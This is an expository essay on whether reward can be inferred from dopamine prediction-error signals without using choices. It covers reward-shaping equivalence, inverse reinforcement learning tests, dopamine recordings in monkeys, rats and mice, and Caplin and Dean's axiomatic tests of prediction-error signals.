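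Recording δ removes one ambiguity that choices leave. Suppose a lever delivers one of two unfamiliar drinks, with equal chances, and the monkey never gets either drink any other way. How often it chooses the lever depends on the drinks' average value, so rewards of 1 and 3 fit its choices as well as rewards of 0 and 4. Once the monkey has learned to expect 2, its errors are −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. We can read those sizes from the recording only if the firing rate rises linearly with δ. Zhu points out that if we know only that firing rises with δ, the recording gives the order of the errors but not their spacing.

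### What would tell the two brains apart

If all values begin at zero, Brains A and B have different prediction errors at the start of training. On the first trial, Brain A's errors are 0 at the light and 1 at the juice, while Brain B's are 0.45 and 0.5. Recording from animals that have never seen the light could therefore help tell the two apart.

But the difference disappears if Brain B starts out expecting something bad from the light, with an initial value of −0.5. Its error at the light is then 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, and its error at the juice is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, the same as Brain A's errors. With a learning rate of 0.5, the light's value then rises to 0.5 in Brain A and to 0 in Brain B, and on the second trial both brains show errors of 0.45 at the light and 0.5 at the juice. Their errors also match on every later trial.

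Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this in general. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts with values higher by Φ. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections at every step. They also choose with identical probabilities, provided that their choices depend only on differences in value. A researcher can therefore attribute any amount of reward to the light, as long as they also assume that the animal was born expecting correspondingly less from it.

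*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, since the two learners must go through the same sequence of experiences. That requirement matters to an engineer comparing two training runs, but it matters less here because two animals that choose with the same probabilities after every possible history will also have the same experiences on average.

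A better objection is that evolution may have given monkeys innate expectations about sweet tastes or snakes, but is unlikely to have given them any about a particular laboratory lamp. The lamp's starting value would have to come from its resemblance to things the monkey already knows, and a value of −0.5 would be an odd coincidence. It is therefore fairly safe to assume a starting value near zero for an arbitrary light or tone, but much less safe for a taste or smell.

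Another test is to deliver juice without warning. Brain A's error is then 1. If every drop is worth 0.5 to Brain B, its error is only 0.5, well below the 0.9 it shows at the trained light. Brain B would still match Brain A only if it got a reward of 1 from an unannounced drop and 0.5 from an announced one. A researcher can rule this out by assuming that a drop is worth the same either way. That assumption is plausible but not trivial, because the worth of juice depends on other circumstances, such as thirst.

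Recording value would also help. A researcher who knew both δ and V could calculate the reward directly, as δ + V(now) − γV(next). Skalse and colleagues show that shaping changes the values of actions even though it doesn't change the choices based on them. But the researcher would first have to find neurons that carry V, and choices can be misleading here. Suppose a tone also predicts one drop of juice and has a potential of zero. While the tone is on, its value is 1 in both brains, whereas the light's value is 1 in Brain A and 0.5 in Brain B. If a monkey with Brain B can choose which cue to receive, it is indifferent, because the reward it gets when the light comes on makes up the difference. But its value neurons would fire more during the tone than during the light. A researcher who looked for neurons whose activity matched the monkey's choices would therefore discard the cells that distinguish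 Brain B from Brain A.

Economists often settle the matter by assumption. Kang describes a method from Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in which the researcher takes the reward for one "anchor" action as known in every situation, for example zero for doing nothing. This rules out shaping, because any potential must leave the reward for doing nothing unchanged. Φ(now) must therefore equal γ times the average Φ(next) when the agent does nothing. Applying that rule repeatedly multiplies the average future Φ by another 0.9 each time, so Φ can only be zero. But if doing nothing is pleasant in some situations and dull in others, the estimated rewards for every other action will be wrong too.

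### Two methods tested on simulated agents

Researchers can check such methods on simulated agents because they know what reward they gave them. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an agent foraging at two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random in each box, and a coloured signal gave an unreliable hint about whether any was there. The agent could walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. Food added 1 to its reward and resting added 0.2, while pressing the button subtracted 0.3 and each step of walking subtracted 0.2. The researchers also gave the agent false beliefs. For instance, it believed that food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.2 at each time step, when the true probability was 0.15.

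Their algorithm estimated the agent's beliefs and costs together from 5,000 time steps of behaviour. It starts by guessing both and works out what the agent probably believed about each box at each moment. It then adjusts its guesses to make the agent's actions more likely, and repeats until the estimates settle.

The estimates were close to the true settings, but they overstated both the agent's expectation of finding food and its penalty for pressing the button. These errors offset each other, so a new agent simulated with the estimated settings behaved almost exactly like the original. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. The result still shows how easily errors in estimated reward and expectations can compensate for each other, even in a method with strong assumptions. The algorithm assumes that the agent understands how the task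 works and is wrong only about the numbers, that it chooses by the softmax rule, and that the researcher can see everything the agent sees.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), by Zhengwei Wu and colleagues, adds neural activity. They first infer an agent's beliefs and rewards from its behaviour, then look for those beliefs, and how they change, in the activity. They tested the method on an artificial neural network trained on a foraging task, according to a seminar abstract by Pitkow. It recovered both the agent's reward and how the network represented its beliefs. But they had inferred the reward from behaviour alone, before using the neural data. The method also assumes that the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs, so it would attribute a strange choice to a false belief or an unusual penalty, and could never show that the agent had chosen against its own reward.

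With real animals, there is no known reward to check against. A conference abstract on the World Wide site describes a similar model of a monkey steering towards targets and concludes that the monkey values targets straight ahead more than those to the side. That may be true, but the monkey might behave in much the same way if turning took effort that the model left out.

In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) apply inverse reinforcement learning to neurons instead of whole animals. They treat each neuron as an agent that decides only whether to fire, and infer the reward the neurons jointly maximise. In their test, eight simulated neurons received an input with two possible values. The network received a reward of 1 if exactly two neurons were active for one input value or exactly six for the other, and 0 otherwise. This rule was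 hard to guess from the trained network's activity, but the algorithm recovered it. The researchers could then use the recovered reward to predict how the remaining neurons would adjust if one died.

The method requires that the neurons already behave optimally, within a limit on how much information each one carries about the others and the input. The current state of the network and its input must also contain everything relevant to what happens next. Under these conditions, the inferred reward is generally unique except for its scale, partly because Chalk and colleagues let reward depend only on the current state, while a shaping term also depends on the next state. The estimate becomes more accurate with more data.

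Chalk and colleagues' method is one of the few here that need no choices from the animal. But the "reward" it infers is whatever a group of neurons functions to produce, which may not be anything the animal values. If the neurons' function is to represent an image accurately, the inferred reward is accuracy. To use this method to learn how much a monkey values juice, a researcher would need some other reason to think that the recorded neurons function to produce what the monkey values.

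## Recordings of dopamine neurons in animals that make no choices

Dopamine neuron activity is the closest thing in a real brain to a perfect recording of δ. Many recordings of these neurons come from animals that make no choices.

### Three responses to light and juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, drew together about a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, an untrained monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and a correct touch brought a drop of fruit juice. Most of the neurons responded in three ways:

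- Early in training, they fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- After several days of training, they fired a burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.
- If the juice failed to arrive after the light, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

Temporal-difference learning predicts the same pattern. The dip is the most striking of the three responses because no stimulus triggers it. It occurs when the juice fails to arrive, so the neurons' activity must reflect when the juice was due as well as whether it was coming. When the experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons again responded to it with a burst. When the juice was late, their activity also dipped at the usual delivery time.

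Each response appeared in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons. Touching a piece of apple and tasting juice produced similar bursts, so the signal doesn't show which reward the animal received. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water produced no such burst. Unfamiliar objects also produced bursts, usually for only a few presentations, so a burst in response to something unexpected doesn't prove that it is rewarding.

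Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers have found it in several species, using several recording methods. It seems clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens.

The monkey in the lever task had no second reward to choose, but whether it got juice depended on what it did, so the task was not quite Pavlovian. In Schultz and colleagues' example of a dip, the juice did not arrive because the monkey had made a mistake. In a true Pavlovian design, neither the animal's preferences nor its skill can affect the outcome, so the design fully meets the requirement that the agent make no choice during the measurement.

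Such a design also makes the recording easier to interpret, because with a single cue there is only one prediction to subtract from the outcome. When an animal faces two offers, that prediction could be the value of the better offer, the value of the chosen one or some mixture.

None of this reveals the reward, r. Schultz and colleagues list what a brain would need to compute δ, starting with "access to a measure of reward value", and in their simulation they set the reward to 1. A trained monkey's neurons don't respond to juice that the monkey still reaches for, so researchers can't read r directly from the recordings and have to infer it from δ.

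### From prediction errors to amounts of reward

The simplest way to do this is to give a monkey juice when it expects nothing, so that δ is close to r. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) delivered up to 12 amounts of juice, from 0.1 to 1.2 millilitres, at unpredictable moments while they recorded 37 dopamine neurons in two monkeys. The first part of the burst was the same for every amount. The later part grew nonlinearly with the amount.

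A bend in that line could mean that an extra tenth of a millilitre is worth more to the monkey at some amounts than at others. It could also mean that the neurons respond weakly to small errors and approach their maximum response for large ones, in which case the bend is not evidence about worth.

Stauffer and colleagues compared the neurons' activity with a utility curve built in the usual way, from choices between gambles and safe amounts. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a safe 0.76 millilitres and a gamble with equal chances of paying 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres. If 0.1 has a utility of 0 and 1.2 has a utility of 1, then 0.76 has a utility of 0.5. The safe amount that the monkey values the same as an equal-chance gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 then has a utility of 0.25, and repeating the process gives enough points to draw a curve. The curve was steepest in the middle, and it predicted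 how the monkeys would value 12 gambles that had not been used to draw it.

The neurons' responses to unannounced juice followed this curve closely, with correlations of 0.94 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. A second experiment, with 83 other neurons, used three gambles that the monkeys had not chosen, which paid 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2. The better outcome of each gamble was a surprise of 0.15 millilitres, but it produced roughly twice the response in the middle gamble, where the curve was steepest, as in the other two. Economists call the curve's slope marginal utility, which is the utility that a little more juice adds.

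The monkeys made no choices during the recordings, but the curve came from choices, so the experiment does not meet the requirement that the calibration use no choice data. The monkeys also licked for longer when a cue signalled a better gamble. This is behaviour without choice, but it was not used to construct the scale.

Three surprises that were equal in millilitres of juice produced unequal bursts of firing, so these neurons don't register juice in millilitres, whatever the relation between an error and the firing it causes. An experimenter could have reached this part of the result without ever offering the monkeys a choice, provided that the monkeys had learned each gamble's odds.

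In principle, the same reasoning could produce a whole scale for r. If a monkey's dopamine neurons show the same burst when it expects 0.5 millilitres and gets 0.6 as when it expects 0.9 and gets 1.2, then those two steps are equal on the neurons' scale. Enough such matches would fix r up to an arbitrary zero and unit, which is as much as we could learn about utility from the gambles. The method would have to assume that the monkey's expectations match its training, and that a given amount is worth the same whether or not a cue announces it.

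Stauffer and colleagues partly did this in a simulation that used the neurons' responses to unannounced juice as the rewards for a temporal-difference model. The model learned the value of two gambles that both averaged 0.65 millilitres. For one monkey's neurons, one gamble paid 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres and the other paid 0.1 or 1.2. The model assigned a higher value to the riskier gamble, as did the monkeys. The recordings therefore predicted a preference without a utility curve among the inputs. If the prediction had failed, though, the natural conclusion would have been that the model or the neurons were at fault, not the monkeys.

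When a gamble paid less than its average, however, the dips in firing across the whole population did not follow the slope of the utility curve. Stauffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to slow down, which would make the dips a poor measure. Alternatively, the curve drawn from choices may misrepresent how bad a disappointment is. If so, the recordings would correct the curve, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

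### The circuit behind the subtraction

Campbell and colleagues avoided the question of what a drop of water is worth by replacing the water with stimulation of dopamine fibres. Natural rewards trigger learning throughout the brain, so they used stimulation to test what the dopamine system could learn by itself. The burst at the odour and the dip when the stimulation was omitted were reliable but small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. They suggest that the stimulation was too weak and local to do more, or that something that normally accompanies a reward was missing.

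They then looked for the source of the prediction in the striatum. Most neurons there belong to one of two types, called D1 and D2 after the dopamine receptors they carry. Over training, D1 neurons responded more and more strongly to the paired odour, while D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons did not respond directly to the dopamine stimulation, so their activity resembled V, a prediction of what was coming, more than r or δ.

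To test whether this activity could produce prediction errors, Campbell and colleagues stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had never learned the task. They used seven patterns of light, including steady trains of pulses and trains that sped up or slowed down. Dopamine rose briefly when a steady train began and dipped when it ended. If D1 activity represents value, these are the errors one would expect when expected reward suddenly increases and then disappears.

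During a long, steady train of stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its resting level, and further below it when the stimulation was stronger. This dip distinguishes a temporal-difference error from a plain rate of change. If value stays at 1, its rate of change is zero, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the error is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. In the theory, the error is slightly negative because the animal has waited and the reward has come no closer.

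The circuit produces this pattern because each pulse of D1 activity first triggers a burst of firing in dopamine neurons, which peaks within a tenth of a second, and then inhibits them for longer. At any moment, current D1 activity therefore excites the dopamine neurons while D1 activity from a moment earlier inhibits them, which approximates γV(next) − V(now). The burst is surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. Campbell and colleagues suspect that D1 neurons cause the burst by silencing other inhibitory cells that normally restrain the dopamine neurons.

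On this account, the balance between burst and inhibition sets the discount factor, γ. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ from the recordings at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier experiment found 0.56 in mice by a different method, though another found about 0.9.

In a further test, Campbell and colleagues injected a drug that silenced the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect real water after an odour. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew sharply, while the response to unexpected water changed little. This is what should happen if the drug removed the mice's prediction of water.

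A researcher who found the neurons that carry V could calculate r from δ, V and γ. Campbell and colleagues found a candidate for V without using choices, by looking at a genetically defined type of cell and how its responses grew with training. They also estimated γ from the circuit. The calculation would still require expressing D1 activity and dopamine activity in the same units. It would also require that no other forecast reach the dopamine neurons, because any such forecast would be mistaken for reward.

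The experiments provide less evidence about where r comes from, since the researchers supplied it with a laser. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw admires the study but says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Kauê Costa, who co-wrote the history of prediction errors, cautions that the mice, which made no choices, showed only changes in facial movement. He would find the claim about the circuit stronger if stimulation altered the animals' choices.

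### Ramps towards expected rewards

Dopamine sometimes rises gradually instead of in brief bursts. Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013), in *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, measured dopamine release in nine rats that ran through mazes for chocolate milk. In the main task, a tone told the rat which way to turn. They mostly found that dopamine climbed from the start of the run until the rat reached the goal. These gradual rises, or ramps, appeared in 75% of sessions in the lower, inner part of the striatum and in 42% in its upper, outer part.

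The ramps peaked at the same height on quick and slow runs, and dopamine stayed roughly level if a rat paused halfway, so the ramps did not track elapsed time. They were higher on the way to a larger reward, even in an S-shaped maze where the rats ran back and forth between the two ends and had no route to choose. When the experimenters swapped the large and small rewards, the ramps changed to match, sometimes within a few trials.

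Dopamine that ramps up as an animal approaches a reward is a problem for the prediction-error theory. If a rat knows its maze, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the reward at the end is 1, then the values of the last three places are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The prediction error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 on moving from the first to the second, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 from the second to the third. Value (V) rises while the error (δ) stays at zero, so a dopamine ramp looks more like V than δ. Anyone who treated the ramp as δ and used the recorded values to calculate reward would infer a small reward at every step of the corridor.

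Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, tested whether dopamine ramps follow value or prediction error by moving mice through a virtual corridor and sometimes teleporting them closer to the goal. After a teleport, dopamine should jump to a higher level and stay there if it follows value, but spike and fall back if it follows prediction error. It spiked, and longer teleports produced larger spikes. Faster movement through the corridor also made the ramps steeper. Kim and colleagues found that the ramps fit prediction error better than value at every stage they examined, from cell firing to dopamine release in the striatum.

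This is strong evidence that ramps reflect changes in value. It doesn't explain why the errors persist, since learning should remove any error an animal could have predicted. Lloyd and Dayan (2015) suggest in *Tamping Ramping*, among other things, that an animal may be unsure when it will act, so each moment of approach resolves a little uncertainty. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the theory also predicts ramps if an animal's internal measure of closeness rises more and more steeply as it nears the goal.

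Another explanation is that the brain keeps two sets of values. The striatum stores one set and updates it slowly through prediction errors. Another system, perhaps in the frontal cortex, works out values from a mental map of the maze and can revise them as soon as the animal finds a reward. The dopamine error then compares a blend of both values for the next place with only the stored value of the present one. If the blend is an equal mixture and the stored values are only half those from the map, the errors ramp up over the last three steps before the final place, from 0.18 to 0.20 to 0.23. Once the stored values catch up, the errors fall to zero.

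If this is right, ramps should fade with long training in a stable maze. Guru and colleagues found in 2020 that ramps did fade in mice that ran between rewards at the two ends of a track, and that they returned when the rewards changed. But Howe and colleagues found no change in ramp size as their rats improved over weeks of training. The rats still made many mistakes, so their stored values may not yet have been accurate.

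If the two-system explanation is right, dopamine could still be a prediction error, but r would be harder to recover because part of the forecast would reach the dopamine neurons without passing through the D1 neurons that Campbell and colleagues recorded. A researcher who subtracted only the D1 forecast would mistake the rest of the forecast for reward.

### Neurons that respond to movement and cues

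Up to 45% of the neurons that Schultz and colleagues described lacked one or another of the standard responses. *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2019) later reported differences among dopamine neurons in a richer task, in which mice made decisions as they navigated a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to what the mice saw, and others to how they moved or to other features of the task. Daw, who worked on the study, had expected the ordinary theory to explain the data, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*.

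Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that dopamine neurons also differ while animals learn simple associations, so the complexity of the maze can't be the whole reason for the differences. They also found that individual neurons mix signals about reward with signals about behaviour. Recording from animals that make no choices therefore doesn't guarantee a signal that is only about reward.

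Daw and his colleagues have replied with a model in which each neuron computes a prediction error from only part of the available information. Suppose a light and a tone come on at different times, and the light adds 0.6 to the monkey's expected reward while the tone adds 0.4. A neuron with input only about the light fires when the light comes on and ignores the tone, and a neuron with input only about the tone does the reverse. Both respond to unexpected juice. The sum of their responses to the cues is the ordinary prediction error. Likewise, a neuron that responds to running could be tracking the part of the expected reward that depends on running, so its response doesn't show that the mouse finds running rewarding.

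The model fits the finding that neurons in the virtual maze differed widely in their responses to cues and movements but responded more uniformly when the reward arrived. If the model is right, one neuron's weak response to a cue may be due to the neuron's limited inputs rather than a low value for the cue, so researchers need to average over many neurons. The model also suggests that responses to unexpected rewards, like those Stauffer and colleagues delivered, are a better place to look for r than responses to cues. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist who favours a different theory, objects in The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively, not quantitatively.

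A more general worry is that researchers could fit almost any recording by assigning each neuron whatever inputs make its activity look like a prediction error. A reward term chosen the same way would measure nothing. One safeguard is to select neurons by anatomy before looking at their responses. Campbell and colleagues did this when they identified dopamine neurons by stimulating their fibres in the nucleus accumbens and detecting the impulses that travelled back to the cell bodies.

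In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) think the original theory is probably too simple. They argue that modified prediction errors can explain both the ramps and the responses to sensation and movement, but that other findings seem to need a different kind of explanation. Some researchers reject prediction errors as an account of dopamine altogether.

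Some dopamine signals don't concern food or drink. The Transmitter describes dopamine neurons that reach the tail of the striatum and respond to threats but not to rewards. It also describes experiments by Jesse Goldberg and colleagues on songbirds, in which dopamine follows errors in the bird's own singing. When a female responded to a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his own singing, and responded to her call instead. If the response to water measures r, water briefly stopped being rewarding for him, and researchers could learn this without offering him a choice. But the recording would look the same if the female's presence had kept the signal about water from reaching those neurons.

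## Tests that define reward by the dopamine response

The prediction error depends on how rewarding an event was and how rewarding the animal expected it to be. Nobody can observe either quantity, so researchers can't directly compare dopamine responses with the error. In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008), the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proposed a test that doesn't require measuring reward or expectation. They applied Samuelson's method to dopamine instead of choices, working out what rules dopamine responses must obey if they are prediction errors for some set of rewards and expectations.

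### Two unknowns in one test

Researchers usually use a model to calculate prediction errors. In *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, for example, Li and colleagues fitted a learning model to people's behaviour in two tasks and used it to calculate a prediction error for each choice. Activity in the lower part of the striatum rose and fell with those errors.

Caplin and Dean object that such a study tests the hypothesis about the brain signal together with a model of what people found rewarding and what they expected. If the match is poor, the signal may still be a perfect prediction error and the learning model wrong. A good match is also hard to interpret. When Caplin and Dean simulated a run of Li and colleagues' experiment and plotted the payments alongside the prediction errors from two different learning models, the three lines almost overlapped. A brain region that registered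 only the payments would therefore have correlated with the models' prediction errors too.

This can happen whenever expectations change slowly compared with payments, because subtracting nearly the same number from every payment leaves the pattern of ups and downs intact. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison can only find the best of the models tested.

### The three axioms

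Caplin and Dean start with an agent who holds a lottery with known chances of various prizes and then receives one of the prizes. For instance, a monkey might see a display showing a 25% chance of juice and a 75% chance of water, and then get the juice. The data are the dopamine responses, written D(z, p) for the response when prize z comes from lottery p.

The responses count as prediction errors if we can find a reward r(z) for each prize, a predicted reward b(p) for each lottery and a rule E for combining them, such that:

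- D(z, p) = E(r(z), b(p)), so nothing else affects the response.
- The response rises with the reward of the prize and falls with the predicted reward of the lottery.
- A lottery that is certain to yield a prize has the same predicted reward as the prize itself.
- The response to a fully expected prize is the same whatever the prize is.

This version of the hypothesis is weak because it doesn't require reward to be proportional to millilitres or dollars, predictions to come from a particular learning rule, or E to be a subtraction. It does assume that rewards and predictions stay fixed during the experiment. If the monkey stopped being thirsty halfway through, its dopamine responses could fail the test even if each was a perfect prediction error.

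Three axioms follow from the definition:

1. **Coherent prize dominance.** If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can yield both.
2. **Coherent lottery dominance.** If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries can yield.
3. **No-surprise equivalence.** All prizes produce the same response when the agent was certain to get them.

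The table gives invented responses, in impulses per second, for a monkey that receives juice or water. The percentages are the chance of juice.

| Signal | Water, 0% | Water, 25% | Water, 75% | Juice, 25% | Juice, 75% | Juice, 100% | Axioms violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | None |
| Signal A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Signal B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
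| Signal C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Surprise | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 and 2 |
| Reward alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

In the first row, the reward is 1 for juice and 0 for water, and the monkey's prediction equals the chance of juice. The response is 5 + 4 × (reward − prediction).

Signal A is stronger for juice than for water in the 25% lottery (8 against 4) but weaker in the 75% lottery (2 against 3), so no fixed rewards for juice and water can explain it. With signal B, the responses to juice imply that the monkey expected less from the 25% lottery than from the 75% lottery, but the responses to water imply the opposite. Signal C is stronger for juice than for water when each was certain to come, although neither was then a surprise.

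A pure surprise signal depends only on how unlikely the outcome was. It is larger for juice when the chance of juice is 25% and larger for water when that chance is 75%, so the ranking of the two prizes reverses. The axioms can therefore distinguish prediction errors from surprise, or salience, which some researchers think dopamine signals instead. A signal that depends on reward but not on expectations fails the third axiom.

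With two prizes, passing all three axioms guarantees that suitable rewards and predictions exist. Caplin and Dean explain in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* that this guarantee fails with more prizes because responses can form a cycle. Suppose that in three lotteries, each offering two prizes, juice produces a larger response than milk, milk a larger response than water, and water a larger response than juice. No two of these lotteries offer the same pair of prizes, so the responses don't violate the first axiom, yet no set of rewards fits them.

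Caplin and Dean close this gap with two technical axioms. One of them, continuity, requires small changes in a lottery to cause only small changes in the response. Adding to each lottery a tiny chance of the prize it lacks therefore leaves its ranking intact. All three lotteries then offer all three prizes, so the first axiom requires all three rankings to hold at once in each lottery, which is impossible.

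### What the axioms leave open

Like utilities inferred from simple choices, the rewards from this procedure are only a ranking. The first row of the table shows that water ranks lowest, then the 25% lottery, the 75% lottery and juice, but not how far apart they are. Caplin and Dean stress that a larger dopamine response doesn't by itself indicate a larger difference in reward, although researchers often treat it that way.

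To measure differences, a researcher must also assume that the response depends only on r(z) minus b(p), so that equal responses mean equal differences. The juice experiments of Stauffer and colleagues suggest building a scale from matching dopamine bursts, which requires this assumption. The researcher must separately assume that the prediction for a lottery is the average of its prizes' rewards, weighted by their chances. Otherwise, a monkey could satisfy the axioms while expecting more from a gamble than the better of the gamble's two prizes could provide.

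The axioms don't determine which end of the ranking is good. Subtracting every number in the first row from 10 gives 5, 6, 8, 2, 4 and 5. These responses also satisfy all three axioms, but they rank water above juice. Neurons that signalled errors in predicting punishment would respond this way, and anyone using the procedure would label the punishment "reward". Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in behaviour.

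The axioms are a strict test of whether a signal is a prediction error, but they don't require the predicted quantity to be reward. If some neurons fired whenever a drink was sweeter than expected, they would pass, even in an animal that was indifferent to sweetness.

Even when the error concerns reward, r(z) corresponds to r + γV(next) in reinforcement learning's temporal-difference equation, not to r alone. For example, someone who sees a message announcing a $5 win hasn't yet received anything they can eat or enjoy.

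The definition also gives each prize a single reward, whichever lottery it came from. Brain B, which found the light itself rewarding, would satisfy the axioms because its prediction errors match Brain A's. But the definition would describe Brain B as Brain A, so the definition removes the ambiguity by assumption.

### Tests on human brain scans

Caplin and Dean first tested the axioms in a study published in 2010 with the neuroscientists Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes the design. The two prizes were winning $5 and losing $5, and five lotteries gave a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. Each participant received $100 to play with and completed 256 trials in the scanner. Fourteen people took part, but the researchers excluded two who moved too much.

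On every trial, participants chose between one of the five lotteries and a decoy before learning the result. But the test used only the brain's response to the result, given the lottery and the prize, and not which option people preferred.

The researchers couldn't observe dopamine directly, so they measured blood oxygen in the nucleus accumbens, which they located mainly by anatomy. As a check, they also selected an area whose activity in a separate part of the data followed the difference between the prize and the lottery's average payout. Dean acknowledges the assumption behind this second method in *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*. The assumption partly brings back the link between reward and dollars that the axioms were meant to avoid.

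All three axioms held in the anatomical region, and the implied rewards and predictions were sensible. The axioms alone don't guarantee sensible rewards, since a brain that ranked losing $5 above winning $5 could also satisfy them.

The researchers pooled the data as if they came from a single person, so the result describes an average that may not hold for every participant. Caplin also reports that the response may combine two signals that differ in timing and size. Blood-oxygen measurements with a resolution of about two seconds are poorly suited to separating them. Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues applied the same criteria to the brain's magnetic fields during a gambling task, partly to establish when such signals occur (*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, 2012).

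Also in 2010, Rutledge and colleagues applied the axioms to more regions, again with people who chose between lotteries. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula violated them, and seemed to follow something closer to salience. This means that no way of defining reward and expectation could make the insula's responses prediction errors, which is a much stronger conclusion than a poor fit to one model. The insula result also shows that real brain signals don't satisfy the axioms automatically.

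### A test on dopamine release in rats

Hart (2012), in *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release*, tested whether dopamine itself obeys the axioms, which a scan can't show. He used electrodes to measure dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats, and he and his colleagues published the experiment in 2014. The prizes were one food pellet or four. Pressing the "rich" lever brought four pellets 75% of the time and one pellet otherwise, and the "poor" lever had the opposite odds. In a later version, the rich lever always gave four pellets and the poor lever always gave one. Four rats, with six working electrodes in total, completed both versions.

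To decide which moment of the dopamine response to test, Hart gave the rats a pellet without warning before each session. The response most often peaked two seconds later, so he averaged dopamine over about a second centred on that point.

- For the first axiom, four pellets produced more dopamine than one in all 12 comparisons (six electrodes and two levers).
- For the second, a prize produced more dopamine when it came from the poor lever in 10 of 12 comparisons.
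- For the third, four guaranteed pellets produced more dopamine than one at four electrodes and less at two, with no significant difference on average.

The evidence for the first axiom is strong. The evidence for the third is weaker, because a test with six electrodes could easily miss a modest difference, so finding none doesn't show that the responses are equal. When Hart tried every other window in the first five seconds, only those centred 2.0 or 2.1 seconds after the reward met his standard for the first two axioms, and some earlier and later windows violated the third. Dopamine release therefore passed the tests for a prediction error only briefly, though Hart had chosen that moment in advance and for an independent reason.

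Hart also found that dopamine rose linearly with the number of pellets received minus the lever's average, with the same slope for negative errors (fewer pellets than average) as for positive ones. This finding goes beyond the axioms because it takes pellets as the unit of reward. It also didn't hold in a Pavlovian experiment in the same dissertation, where a negative error meant getting no food. In that experiment, the slope was 0.56 for positive errors and 0.11 for negative ones, the latter indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who inferred amounts of reward from the size of the dopamine response would therefore get different answers from the two experiments.

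Half of the trials in the lever experiment offered the rats a choice. On the others, only one lever worked. The dopamine responses Hart reports for each lever and prize come from these forced trials, so the rats weren't choosing between levers during the most important measurements.

Choices still influenced which data Hart used. He kept a session only if the rat had picked the rich lever on at least 49 of its 80 free choices, and otherwise sent the rat back for more training. This was a reasonable way to check that the rats had learned the odds. But if a rat's dopamine responses had implied a higher value for the rich lever while the rat steadily chose the poor one, Hart would have excluded the session, so he couldn't have found the most interesting kind of conflict between dopamine and choice.

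### Dopamine in the place of choice

Caplin and Dean's method defines reward without using choices, so in principle a researcher could apply it to an animal that never chose anything. Caplin and Dean still wanted choices in the data, and complain that purely Pavlovian experiments make an economic interpretation impossible. They describe a further condition, choice consistency, which requires that an agent always pick the lottery with the highest predicted reward, as defined by its dopamine response. The three axioms can hold when this condition fails, so an agent that satisfies them can still choose a lottery with a lower predicted reward.

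Whether this definition avoids the circularity of revealed preference depends on the claim being made. The claim that dopamine responses are prediction errors about something can be tested and could be false. Activity in the insula, for example, fails the same test. But the claim that juice is rewarding because dopamine responds to it in this way explains nothing, because the definition equates being rewarding with producing that response. Utility fails to explain choice for the same reason when it is defined by choice. Caplin and Dean's approach is therefore still circular, with dopamine in place of choice, but it provides a second ranking, from different data, to compare with the ranking from choices.

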